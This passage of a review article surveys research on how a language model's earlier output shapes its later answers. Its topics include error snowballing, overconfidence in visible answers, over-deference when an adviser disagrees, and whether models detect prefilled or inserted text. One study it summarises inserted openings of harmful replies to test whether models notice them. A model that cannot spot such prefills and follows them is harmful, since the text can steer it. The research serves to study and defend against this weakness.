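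The restriction solves only part of the problem. Suppose half of the mixed answers are on easier topics, where 20 per cent of claims are false, and half are on harder topics, where 60 per cent are false. Suppose also that claims within an answer don't influence each other. A false claim is more likely to come from a harder topic, so the next claim has a 50 per cent chance of being false, compared with 33 per cent after a true claim. The ratio is 1.5 even though there is no snowballing.

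Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-4o, a larger commercial model. They asked it for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and the share of correct facts fell from 94.5 to 90.5 per cent as the biographies got longer. To explain the drop, they tested whether early errors cause later ones, whether a long context itself lowers accuracy, and whether the model runs out of reliable facts.

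The first test measured how strongly an error at one position in an answer predicted an error at the next, relative to that answer's average. This removes differences in difficulty between answers. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. The corresponding figure for Chakrabarti's 8-billion-parameter model is roughly 0.21, the gap between 50 and 29 per cent, but it still includes some difference between topics. The two results may therefore be closer than the conclusions suggest.

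They then deliberately changed a detail in the first sentence of each biography, such as a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. In the second sentence, 91.5 per cent of the facts were correct, compared with 92.0 per cent after the original opening. Over all the later sentences, accuracy was slightly higher after the false opening (91.2 per cent) than after the true one (90.8 per cent). A predictor that took the error as a sign of a careless writer would have made more mistakes.

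GPT-4o wrote about equally accurate sections on a person's career whether it had first written 100 or over 400 words on another part of their life. Accuracy depended more on how much it wrote about one subject. When it wrote 200 words on each of two subjects in one answer, the share of correct facts was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than when it wrote 400 words on each in separate answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly runs out of facts it has learned reliably.

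Running out of facts could also explain much of the rise in Chakrabarti's first table. A larger model has more reliable facts for its opening sentences, and its error rate then climbs as it uses them up.

A wrong date of birth rarely affects what comes later in a biography, so the error is unlikely to spread. In the prime-number questions, the explanation was there only to support the wrong answer. The evidence for snowballing is therefore much stronger when later statements depend on an earlier one than when they merely come after it.

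### Bias and risk

Chakrabarti offers a more specific explanation that compares the model with a larger one, called the oracle. For each possible next token, the disagreement between them is

δ = log(probability from the model) − log(probability from the oracle)

The bias is the average of δ over the tokens the model might pick, and the risk is the variance of δ over the same tokens. The average of δ² equals the square of the bias plus the risk.

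Suppose a model is about to write a year of birth and gives 1942 a probability of 0.9 and 1943 a probability of 0.1. The oracle gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then δ is about −0.1 for 1942 and 2.3 for 1943, so the bias is 0.14 and the risk 0.52. The model and the oracle nearly agree on average, but one time in ten the model will pick 1943, which has a probability of only 0.01 under the oracle. Every later token then has to fit that year, so in Chakrabarti's terms, sampling has turned risk into bias.

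Both quantities shrank as the models grew, but the squared bias shrank faster. Risk's share of the squared disagreement therefore rose from 31 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 49 per cent at 14 billion.

The model's own probabilities aren't enough to determine the risk. In the example, the entropy of its prediction for the year is 0.33. The entropy would be the same if the oracle also gave 0.9 and 0.1, but the risk would be zero. Chakrabarti found that entropy jumped at the first false claim of an answer and lost half of that jump within one token, while the risk took three to five tokens to lose half of its jump. That is still short, because the answers contained only about one claim per 30 tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the risk, measured as a standard deviation, later settled just 9 per cent above its level before the false claim. The link from one claim to the next therefore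 seems weak.

### Reducing the risk

Chakrabarti then tried to reduce the risk directly. The oracle ran alongside the model and signalled whenever the model gave an unusually low probability to the oracle's preferred token. For the next two tokens or so, a formula adjusted the model's probabilities so that its disagreement with the oracle varied less from token to token, while the average disagreement stayed the same. The model then continued on its own until the next signal.

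With the best setting for each of six models, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 per cent. For the 8-billion Qwen model, it dropped from 34.6 to 12.8 per cent. The answers stayed about as long and contained nearly as many claims. Increasing the spread instead of reducing it didn't help in the four models where the method allowed this test, so just disturbing the probabilities isn't enough to improve the answers.

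These reductions probably overstate what the method would achieve on new answers. The Qwen and OLMo models had only about 20 original answers each. Chakrabarti tried a range of settings and reported the best one for each model from the same data, calling the result a ceiling. The method also needs the oracle, and anyone who has a better model could let it write the answer.

The oracle also makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. A model seldom picks a token to which the oracle assigns a much higher probability than it does. The chance of picking one with at least 20 times the probability under the oracle is at most 1 in 20. There is no such limit on how often the model picks tokens that are much less likely under the oracle. The tokens that stand out most are therefore usually those with almost no probability under the oracle, and the method makes these less likely. Because the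 average must stay the same, the oracle's most likely tokens can lose probability too, so the method doesn't simply copy the oracle's answer. But the oracle's knowledge still determines which tokens the method suppresses.

A second experiment came closer to testing snowballing. Chakrabarti selected answers with two false claims in a row and reduced the risk only in the tokens between them. This prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second false claims. But because every selected answer had a false second claim, generating that part again would make some of these claims true even without the intervention. In the previous table, 32 to 50 per cent of the claims after a false claim were true in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the intervention prevented 21 to 52 per cent of the second false claims in these models. Generating the same passage again with unchanged probabilities would be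 a fairer comparison.

### Why uncertainty checks miss later errors

Some methods for detecting false claims use the model's own uncertainty. A well-known one, semantic entropy, measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question many times. Chakrabarti computed it for every false claim, using 25 answers to each prompt. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer, and the claims that followed another were almost four times as common.

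Chakrabarti attributes this to commitment. Once the model has made a false claim, the rest of the text follows easily from it, so the model's probabilities look confident. The risk is defined by comparing those probabilities with an outside source, which a method that uses only the probabilities can't do.

This explanation fits methods that follow the probabilities within one answer, but not semantic entropy as Chakrabarti used it. All 25 answers started from the prompt, so the other 24 were not continuing from the false claim. Another explanation is that later claims are often details that the other answers don't mention. If one answer supports a claim and the other 24 don't address it, the entropy is about 0.17, which is also the average measured for later false claims in the 8-billion-parameter model. The method would then miss these claims because it has too little to compare.

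The labels in Chakrabarti's study are also open to doubt, because they come from a single language model and nobody checked a sample by hand. The study is a single-author preprint from July 2026 and includes no frontier commercial model. Zhao and colleagues tested one and found little sign that errors spread. They also used a language model to label the facts, but its labels matched those of human reviewers on 89 per cent of a sample.

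### When the first token is wrong

Neither study shows whether one wrong token can keep a model from giving an answer it could otherwise have produced. Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this with short factual questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a preprint from October 2026. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. The models were from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the first token would have been the whole answer.

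Giving a model the correct first token of its answer fixed between a fifth and a half of its errors on three English question sets. The share was 40 to 50 per cent for all but the three weakest models. Larger models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters, made fewer errors, but the first token fixed about the same share of them. Starting with a random token made the answers worse, and starting with a general opening phrase made no difference.

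The model's uncertainty was highest at the first token, and uncertainty there predicted whether the answer was right almost as well as uncertainty over the whole answer did. This fits Chakrabarti's finding that uncertainty is easiest to see when the model commits to an answer. The correct first token had often been a close second choice. Supplying it fixed about two thirds of the errors when the model had ranked it second to fifth, but under a third when it ranked below the top thousand.

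A hint can also help someone who doesn't know the answer. For example, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P may guess Paris. Sok and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, the models reasoned through each question step by step 16 times without any hint, and a question counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. Llama 3.1 8B solved 77 per cent of the questions that the hint had fixed and 59 per cent of all the questions it had originally got wrong. So it could often reach the answer by itself, although counting any success in 16 attempts is generous.

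Second, they took questions where the correct first token wasn't among the model's likely choices, and had each model continue from that token and from a wrong one. The wrong token came from the answer to a similar question, and the model considered the two about equally likely. The four models were less uncertain when continuing from the correct token in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A model would get the same result if it always favoured the correct token on 20 to 33 per cent of the questions and guessed on the rest. This suggests the models had stored some knowledge of the answers, though they may have had none for most of these questions.

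The models also changed their answers slightly more often after the wrong token than after the right one (78 versus 74 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B). After a wrong token, they usually wrote an incorrect name or date of the right kind. They therefore followed the opening they were given whether or not it led to the truth, as expected from faithful continuation.

This is direct evidence that a single early token can hide an answer the model could have given, which the separate questions in the 2023 study could only suggest. However, the researchers have so far tried the method only on short answers. These can't show whether the model's own wrong token makes it more confident about the facts, because the rest of a short answer mostly just completes a name.

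Finding the right opening without help is much harder. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 first characters for its answer to each question and choose the answer it was most confident in. At least one answer was correct for two thirds of the questions, but choosing by confidence gained only about as much as beam search. The model was usually more confident in the opening it would have chosen anyway.

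## How much an earlier answer shifts the next one

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model grows more confident in what it has already written. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, they asked each question twice and varied whether the model could see its first answer when it gave the second.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

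Each question gave two options for a city's latitude, for example 16.8 (a) or 25.3 (b) for Ban Pa Sak, and the model replied with one letter. The researchers rescaled the model's probabilities to roughly match how often it was right, then took the probability of the letter it chose as its confidence.

A second prompt repeated the question and the model's reply. In half the trials the reply appeared as written, and in the other half the researchers replaced its letter with "xx". The user's next message reported another language model's answer and how often that model was right, from 50 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The model then gave its final answer.

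Researchers couldn't run this experiment on people, because people remember what they said a minute ago. A language model's only record of an earlier exchange is the text in its prompt, so replacing its answer with "xx" removes the answer from that record, while the researchers keep the confidence they measured.

Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions. It changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Most of the gap comes from trials where the adviser disagreed, in which the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. When the adviser gave no answer, the model never switched if it could see its first answer, but judging from the averages, it switched roughly one time in eight if it couldn't, because of random sampling and the changed wording.

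People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people and found that models may also favour their own initial choices in their judgements.

Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, by 0.21 on average. This error is clearest in the trials without advice. The first answer was a random draw from probabilities that the network can recompute from the question, so seeing it should change nothing. In these trials, the final confidence had an average error of 0.001 when the answer was hidden and was 0.21 too high when it was visible.

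If the model starts with a confidence of 0.75 in an answer, a rise of 0.21 brings it to 0.96, which multiplies the odds by eight. An independent adviser would have to be right 89 per cent of the time to justify that increase. The model was right on about 76 per cent of such questions, so it gave its own guess more weight than a second opinion from an equally accurate model would deserve.

The "xx" is unusual in a conversation and could affect the model by itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used a similar blanked-out history. Most of the models it tested did not spread their answers more widely than usual when the rest of the prompt was neutral. But when asked to give a different answer from the blanked-out one, many models changed their answer more often than under the neutral prompt, which suggests that they could partly work out what they had said. The hidden condition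 may therefore not fully hide the earlier answer, and the true effect of a visible answer could be larger than measured.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same model that clung to its answer also gave in too easily when the adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues measured this against an ideal observer that combines its own confidence p with the adviser's accuracy r. If the adviser picks the other option, the confidence should become

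p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose a model gives its answer to a two-choice question a probability of p = 0.8, and an adviser who is right with probability r = 0.7 disagrees. An ideal observer's confidence would fall to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63, so it would keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence after disagreement by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In this example, its confidence would fall from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, the change was only 1.1 times the ideal.

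The average ratio of 2.58 is a rough summary because the ratio is undefined when the adviser is right half the time, as the ideal change is then zero. The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers are easier to interpret. An ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, but Gemma switched more than half the time at confidence levels much higher than the adviser's accuracy.

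| Accuracy of the dissenting adviser | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Although the prompt stated that 50 per cent was random chance, a contradictory coin flip still overturned most answers when the model's confidence was below 0.77.

In an ordinary conversation the earlier answer stays visible, so both errors occur together. The next table shows how far three models' final confidence in their first answer was above or below the ideal value.

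| Adviser | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Gives no answer | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

When the adviser disagrees and the answer is visible, the two Gemma models end up close to the ideal because the boost from seeing the answer offsets their overreaction to criticism. In GPT-4o, the overreaction outweighs the boost. It switched answers in 83.8 per cent of these trials, only slightly less than the 87.9 per cent when its answer was hidden. Without advice, it changed a visible answer only 0.7 per cent of the time, so a user who never objects would not see how readily it switches.

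Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human ratings may cause the overreaction to disagreement, because it can teach a model to defer to whoever it is talking to. They didn't compare models with and without this training. Simple deference would also make a model overreact to agreement, but these models barely did.

To test whether the two tendencies hold elsewhere, the researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, with terms for initial confidence, advice and visibility. The fitted model closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems.

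### Copying, context and ownership

A visible answer could have these effects for dull reasons, and the researchers ran three further experiments to rule some of them out.

The model might copy the letter it sees without considering the question again. One experiment tested this by asking which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task the model never gets wrong. Its correct answer was sometimes replaced with the wrong one. The model changed the visible answer in 74.5 per cent of these cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when its own correct answer was visible, so it did process the question again. But this result covers only questions the model can answer reliably. It may rely more on the visible letter when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

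Information in the prompt might also outweigh anything the model learned in training, so the researchers invented 400 cities with random four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The question and the earlier answer then drew on the same source. The model still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2 per cent) than when it was hidden (33.2 per cent).

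In the third experiment, the user's message attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, a difference that chance could easily produce.

An ideal observer would do the reverse. A similar model's answer is a second opinion and should raise confidence somewhat, whereas the model's own answer should not. The model may have given the other model's answer no weight because the prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown.

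The bias appeared in other models too. OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer 18.1 per cent of the time when that answer was visible and 42.6 per cent when it was hidden, though it was tested on only 150 questions per condition. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could not be assessed because it switched more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed.

Later work suggests that the size of the effect varies a lot between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), an agent answered a question and then faced a group of agents that gave a different answer. In an exploratory comparison, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89 per cent when it couldn't. Two other models also gave in less often when they could see their answer, but a Llama model gave in less often when it couldn't.

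Labeling a text as the model's own can affect its answers even if the model didn't write the text in that conversation. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their answer. All seven changed their answer more often when told they had produced the argument in an earlier session than when the same argument was anonymous, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The label therefore seems to add weight to whatever text it is attached to, even one that contradicts the model's current answer.

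### When the next question is different

In these experiments the model answers the same question twice, so a visible answer might affect the second reply only because the model repeats it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, instead made the second question different from the first. He chose 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each kind of subject. For chess, these include whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is dangerous. Pairing the different questions about each subject, in both orders, gives 3,600 pairs.

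The system prompt, which sets the model's role, told it to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong placed the first question in the user's turn and inserted "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn. He then asked the second question and read off the log-odds of "Yes", the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "No". The effect of the first answer, which he calls the coupling, is

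coupling = log-odds of Yes after a first "Yes" − log-odds of Yes after a first "No"

If a model gives a second "Yes" a probability of 0.6 after a first "Yes" and 0.5 after a first "No", the coupling is the difference in log-odds, 0.41. The two conversations differ only in the token for the first answer, so that token must cause the difference.

Armstrong tested 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In 21 of them, the first answer shifted the probability that the second answer would be "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the shift was 71 points.

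More surprisingly, an earlier answer doesn't always shift later ones in the same direction. In all three of the study's models without instruction tuning, a first "Yes" usually made a second "Yes" more likely. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, it made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half of the pairs. This needn't be inconsistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby.

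### One direction inside the network

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Armstrong compared the lists at the answer token when the answer was "Yes" and when it was "No". The difference is a direction in the space of possible lists, which he calls the question's commitment direction. It depends only on the first question, because the model hasn't received the second one yet.

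Two questions with similar commitment directions tended to have a positive coupling, and the similarity predicted the coupling for subjects that Armstrong had held out. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models and was higher in larger ones. It was still 0.27 to 0.68 after he controlled for how similar the wording of the questions was.

He then averaged the commitment directions over many questions to get one shared direction, g. To remove its influence, he overwrote the part of each list of numbers h that lies along g with the average value m from ordinary text:

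h ← h − ((h · g) − m) × g

He applied this in the layers where later tokens pick up information from the answer. At most 17 per cent of the coupling remained in any model, even when he separated the questions by how sure the model was. Using a random direction instead left 75 to 106 per cent in the instruction-tuned models. A single direction, the same for chess as for politicians, therefore accounts for most of the effect.

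This is less surprising than it may seem, because Armstrong built the direction from the difference between "Yes" and "No". Removing it should remove much of what distinguishes conversations with one answer from those with the other. The comparison with a random direction shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that Armstrong's direction represents a commitment. He didn't test whether a "Yes" from a user would produce the same direction, so it could just represent that the last answer was yes.

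### The same direction, read differently

The later parts of the network use this direction differently in different models. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models and all three raw predictors, ten attention heads could reproduce the whole coupling. In the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the ten most important heads reproduced only 28 to 40 per cent of it, because many more heads contributed.

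Instruction tuning also reversed the sign of the effect for more questions. Armstrong took conversations in which the first answer was "No" and pushed the model's internal state a fixed distance towards "Yes" along the shared direction. This lowered the chance that the second answer would be "Yes" for 0 to 21 per cent of the questions in the raw predictors, and for 14 to 49 per cent in the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release of one of the tuned models, the share was 96 per cent.

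That model's answers also depended strongly on its system prompt. When the prompt cast it as a survey respondent, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 12 per cent of question pairs. When the prompt called it a helpful assistant, the share was 81 per cent. The questions meant the same thing under both prompts, so logical consistency alone can't explain the model's answers. Five other models showed no such reversal.

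Removing the direction can also make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. In Gemma 2 27B, it raised perplexity more than fifteenfold. Most of this increase came from altering the first token. Many transformers direct a large share of their attention to that token whatever it is, and its activations can be extremely large. When Armstrong left the first token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3 per cent in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, while the coupling stayed almost as low as with the direction removed from every token.

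Even then, the change affected answers to questions asked on their own, where the model had no earlier answer to stick to. Sixteen of the 19 models gave the same answer as before at least 90 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B did so for 78 per cent, Qwen3-4B for 66 per cent and Qwen3-1.7B for 60 per cent. Armstrong concludes that the direction represents part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. He advises testing the method on the task at hand before using it in practice. He didn't test it on tasks that need consistent answers, such as continuing a story.

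### Evidence, consistency or role-play

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence behind it. This is close to self-delusion, in which a model mistakes its own output for evidence about a hidden variable, here the latitude.

The ownership experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because an answer from another model would also have evidence behind it and so should have raised confidence too. Conversational consistency explains the result better. In ordinary text, a speaker who has just said "b" and heard no objection nearly always says "b" again, but has no reason to stick to someone else's answer. A model that faithfully continued such a conversation would behave as Gemma did.

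The confidence figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they measure the probability that the model writes "b" after "My final answer is:". That probability can rise because the model now treats 25.3 as a more likely latitude, or because it predicts that speakers will repeat themselves. A better test would be to ask the model about something that follows from the latitude but doesn't repeat the answer, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies north of another city.

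Consistency can also be reasonable when a question has no verifiable right answer. An earlier answer to such a question is evidence of the values of whoever gave it, and a person who has put privacy ahead of security should have a reason before reversing. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas of this kind, along with an invented earlier position that they attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. Positions presented as the model's own had more influence, although the models had no way to check whether they had ever held them.

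Most of Armstrong's experiment asked the model to play a survey respondent, which offers another explanation for the results. The first answer then helps establish which adult the model is playing, so the model is right to take it into account when answering the next question. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) notes that question-order effects are pervasive and well documented in human surveys. A good imitation of a respondent would therefore include them.

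Role-play probably isn't the whole explanation. Armstrong repeated the test in six models with the assistant prompt, and the similarity of two questions' directions predicted the coupling about as well as before. But an assistant that calls chess a sport has adopted a definition of "sport", and it should probably use the same definition for the next question.

Finally, a model may be right to trust an earlier answer if it can no longer see the reasoning behind it. Someone who worked out a sum yesterday and kept only the result should rely on it. This doesn't justify Gemma's extra confidence, because its single-letter answer had no reasoning behind it. It may partly justify o1-preview's reliance on its earlier answer, since o1-preview reasons at length before it answers and would have had to redo that work.

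Human text contains many answers that people thought about and few that were chosen at random, so a model trained on it could sensibly learn to give any stated answer some credit. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer was its own, but neither they nor Armstrong told it how that answer had been produced. One test would be to tell the model that a coin flip chose the answer. If the model then stopped favouring the answer, it had been treating it as evidence. If it still favoured the answer, consistency or copying would be the better explanation.

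## Whether a model can tell its own words from outside information

In the causal account, a model should learn from outside information but not from its own words, so it has to tell the two apart. Gemma treated an answer differently when the prompt attributed it to another model. In an ordinary conversation, without such a label, a model has to infer who wrote what from the text and its own computations.

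### What marks a token's author

A chat program joins a conversation into one sequence of tokens before passing it to the model. Special tokens called role tags mark where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant (the model's own role) or a tool such as a search engine. Position also helps identify the speaker, because the text after a question is usually the answer. In text without tags, a label such as "Human:" at the start of a line can identify the speaker.

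A tag shows whose turn the text is in, not necessarily who wrote it. Developers and researchers can write the start of a model's reply or replace one of its earlier replies. This is called prefilling, and the inserted text still carries the assistant's tag.

The third clue comes from the network's activations. At each position, the network predicts the next token, and later positions can draw on the activations behind that prediction. If a reply contains a strange word, the model could therefore compare the word with what it had predicted. But these activations depend only on the text, so they are the same whether the model generated the word or somebody inserted it, and the only sign of an insertion is that the word fits the prediction poorly.

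Suppose half of all one-word replies are insertions drawn at random from 1,000 words, and the model wrote the rest. If the model had given the word a probability of 0.2, the odds are 200 to 1 that it wrote the word itself. If it had given the word a probability of one in 100,000, the odds are 100 to 1 that somebody inserted it. Longer passages provide more evidence. If each token is on average 1.1 times as likely under another writer as under the model, 100 tokens multiply the odds of an insertion by about 14,000. Comparing probabilities can't detect an inserted passage of any length if it closely matches the model's own predictions.

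### Inserting a word into the reply

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models use their earlier activations in this way. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

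The models could have concluded that they hadn't meant to say "bread" by rereading the sentence and judging the word an unlikely reply. To test whether they also used their earlier internal state, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to its activations while it read the sentence. The model then tended to say that it had meant "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

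Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the concept made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word less often, but only when he planted it in layers slightly past the middle of the network. Planting it afterward, while the model read the question about its intentions, had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models.

The experiment shows that the model's answer depends partly on activations from before the inserted word, but not that the model remembers an intention. Planting "bread" in those activations may make the sentence seem to be about bread, and a model that reconsidered the altered sentence would then find "bread" a natural reply. Lindsey accepts that models could draw on anything between the raw text and a finished plan for the reply.

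A separate test better shows how reliable these abilities are. Lindsey told the models he might plant a concept and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported one. He stresses that the models usually fail and that planting concepts puts a model in a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

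A model can also deny intending a reply because of the reply's content. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) inserted the openings of harmful replies into the output of ten open models, then asked Lindsey's question. The models still described about a quarter of those replies as intended. Their ability to deny intending the rest came largely from their training to refuse harmful requests.

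### Supplied and generated words

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

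In the first experiment, the question came straight after each pair, either in the same message or a few turns later. All six models identified their own words every time, but they did less well on supplied words. Llama 3.3 70B identified supplied words correctly 94 per cent of the time in a single message and 100 per cent over several turns, while Gemma 3 12B managed only 48 per cent over several turns. Gemma claimed about half of the supplied words as its own, so its perfect score on its own words partly reflects a tendency to claim words.

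Some of these errors began before the source question, when the model should have repeated a supplied word but wrote a different one. Such a substitution was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer about the source. The question then has no good answer, because the word in the reply is the model's own.

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about their sources. In some runs, they received feedback after each response. The next table shows how often they identified the source correctly, averaged over the six models.

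| | Supplied words | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models attributed 62 per cent of their own words to the user, compared with 76 per cent of the words the user had supplied. Their average accuracy over both kinds was 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Feedback removed their tendency to favour the answer "supplied" but left this average unchanged. Most models could barely tell the two kinds apart without feedback, though Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B was wrong more often than right.

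A person in such a test has to remember, but a language model could look the answer up in the conversation, where supplied words appear in the user's turns and generated words appear only in the model's. The models either didn't use this information or no longer had it. Ranjan and colleagues used the default context length of the program that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded this limit, its earliest pairs would have been missing from the input.

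Mistaking their own words for the user's is the error that would lead models to self-delusion, and after a delay they made it more often than the reverse error. But the experiment tested only how the models answered when asked where a word came from. The words were arbitrary, so the results don't show whether a model that misattributes its own claim also relies on it more.

### The dispute over self-recognition

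Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng tested whether a model recognises its own writing when the text arrives without any conversation around it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), they argued that models can do this, and that they also prefer their own texts when they act as judges. The concern was that a model grading several answers would unfairly favour its own.

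*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct two texts at a time and asked which one it had written. The model picked its own text over a human's more often than chance in all four datasets, and over another AI model's in three of them. When the researchers evened out differences in text length, its ability to tell its own text from other models' text disappeared or shrank sharply, except when the other text came from its base model, whose text can be degenerate. It could still tell its own text from human text, though mostly less well. This could mean that it recognises the style of AI assistants in general.

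Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, had ten models write questions, similar to a bank's security questions, meant to help them recognise their own answers. Each model then tried to pick out its own answers from among others. None did so consistently. The models tended to choose the answer they considered best, and largely agreed on which models gave the best answers. A model that writes good answers could therefore seem to recognise itself just by choosing the best one.

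Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, call the gains reported by Panickssery and his colleagues minimal. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged whether it had written each text. A model that always said no would be right 90 per cent of the time, but the models averaged 82 per cent on the short texts and 72 per cent on the long ones.

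When the models had to choose which of the ten models wrote a text, they were right 10.3 to 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On the long texts, they chose GPT or Claude models 97.7 per cent of the time, though those models had written 40 per cent of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right about all its own texts and wrong about all the others, which shows no ability to tell them apart.

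Comparing two texts needs only a sense of which one is more familiar or better, but picking the author from a list also requires knowledge of the model's own name and reputation. GPT-5 once ruled out GPT-5 on the grounds that no such model had been released. When asked whether it had written a text, it leaned towards no, reasoning that it shouldn't claim authorship without certainty. Models may also have little knowledge specific to themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' predictions of their own behaviour were no more accurate than their answers to the same question about AI agents in general.

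The later studies therefore give good reason to doubt that these models recognise their own style reliably. Newer models may do better, since some can now name a familiar human reviewer from a single text. But the tests are weak evidence about ordinary conversation, where a model also has role tags and the activations from earlier in the text, and so could identify its own turns even if it failed every test.

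### Recognising a text and still following it

Even a model that recognises its own text may use it as evidence. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating recognising text from using it as evidence. The researchers started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. They counted detection when the model, asked afterwards, said that some of its earlier text wasn't its own, and resistance when its final answer moved away from the inserted argument.

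The researchers inserted text into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged unaltered text. The next table combines the detection and resistance figures. Its columns for text the model both detected and resisted, and for text it neither detected nor resisted, are calculated from the reported figures.

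| Inserted text | Detected, followed | Detected, resisted | Not detected, resisted | Not detected, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 24% | 25% | 40% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | at most 7% | 12% | at least 53% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 5% | 28% | 63% |

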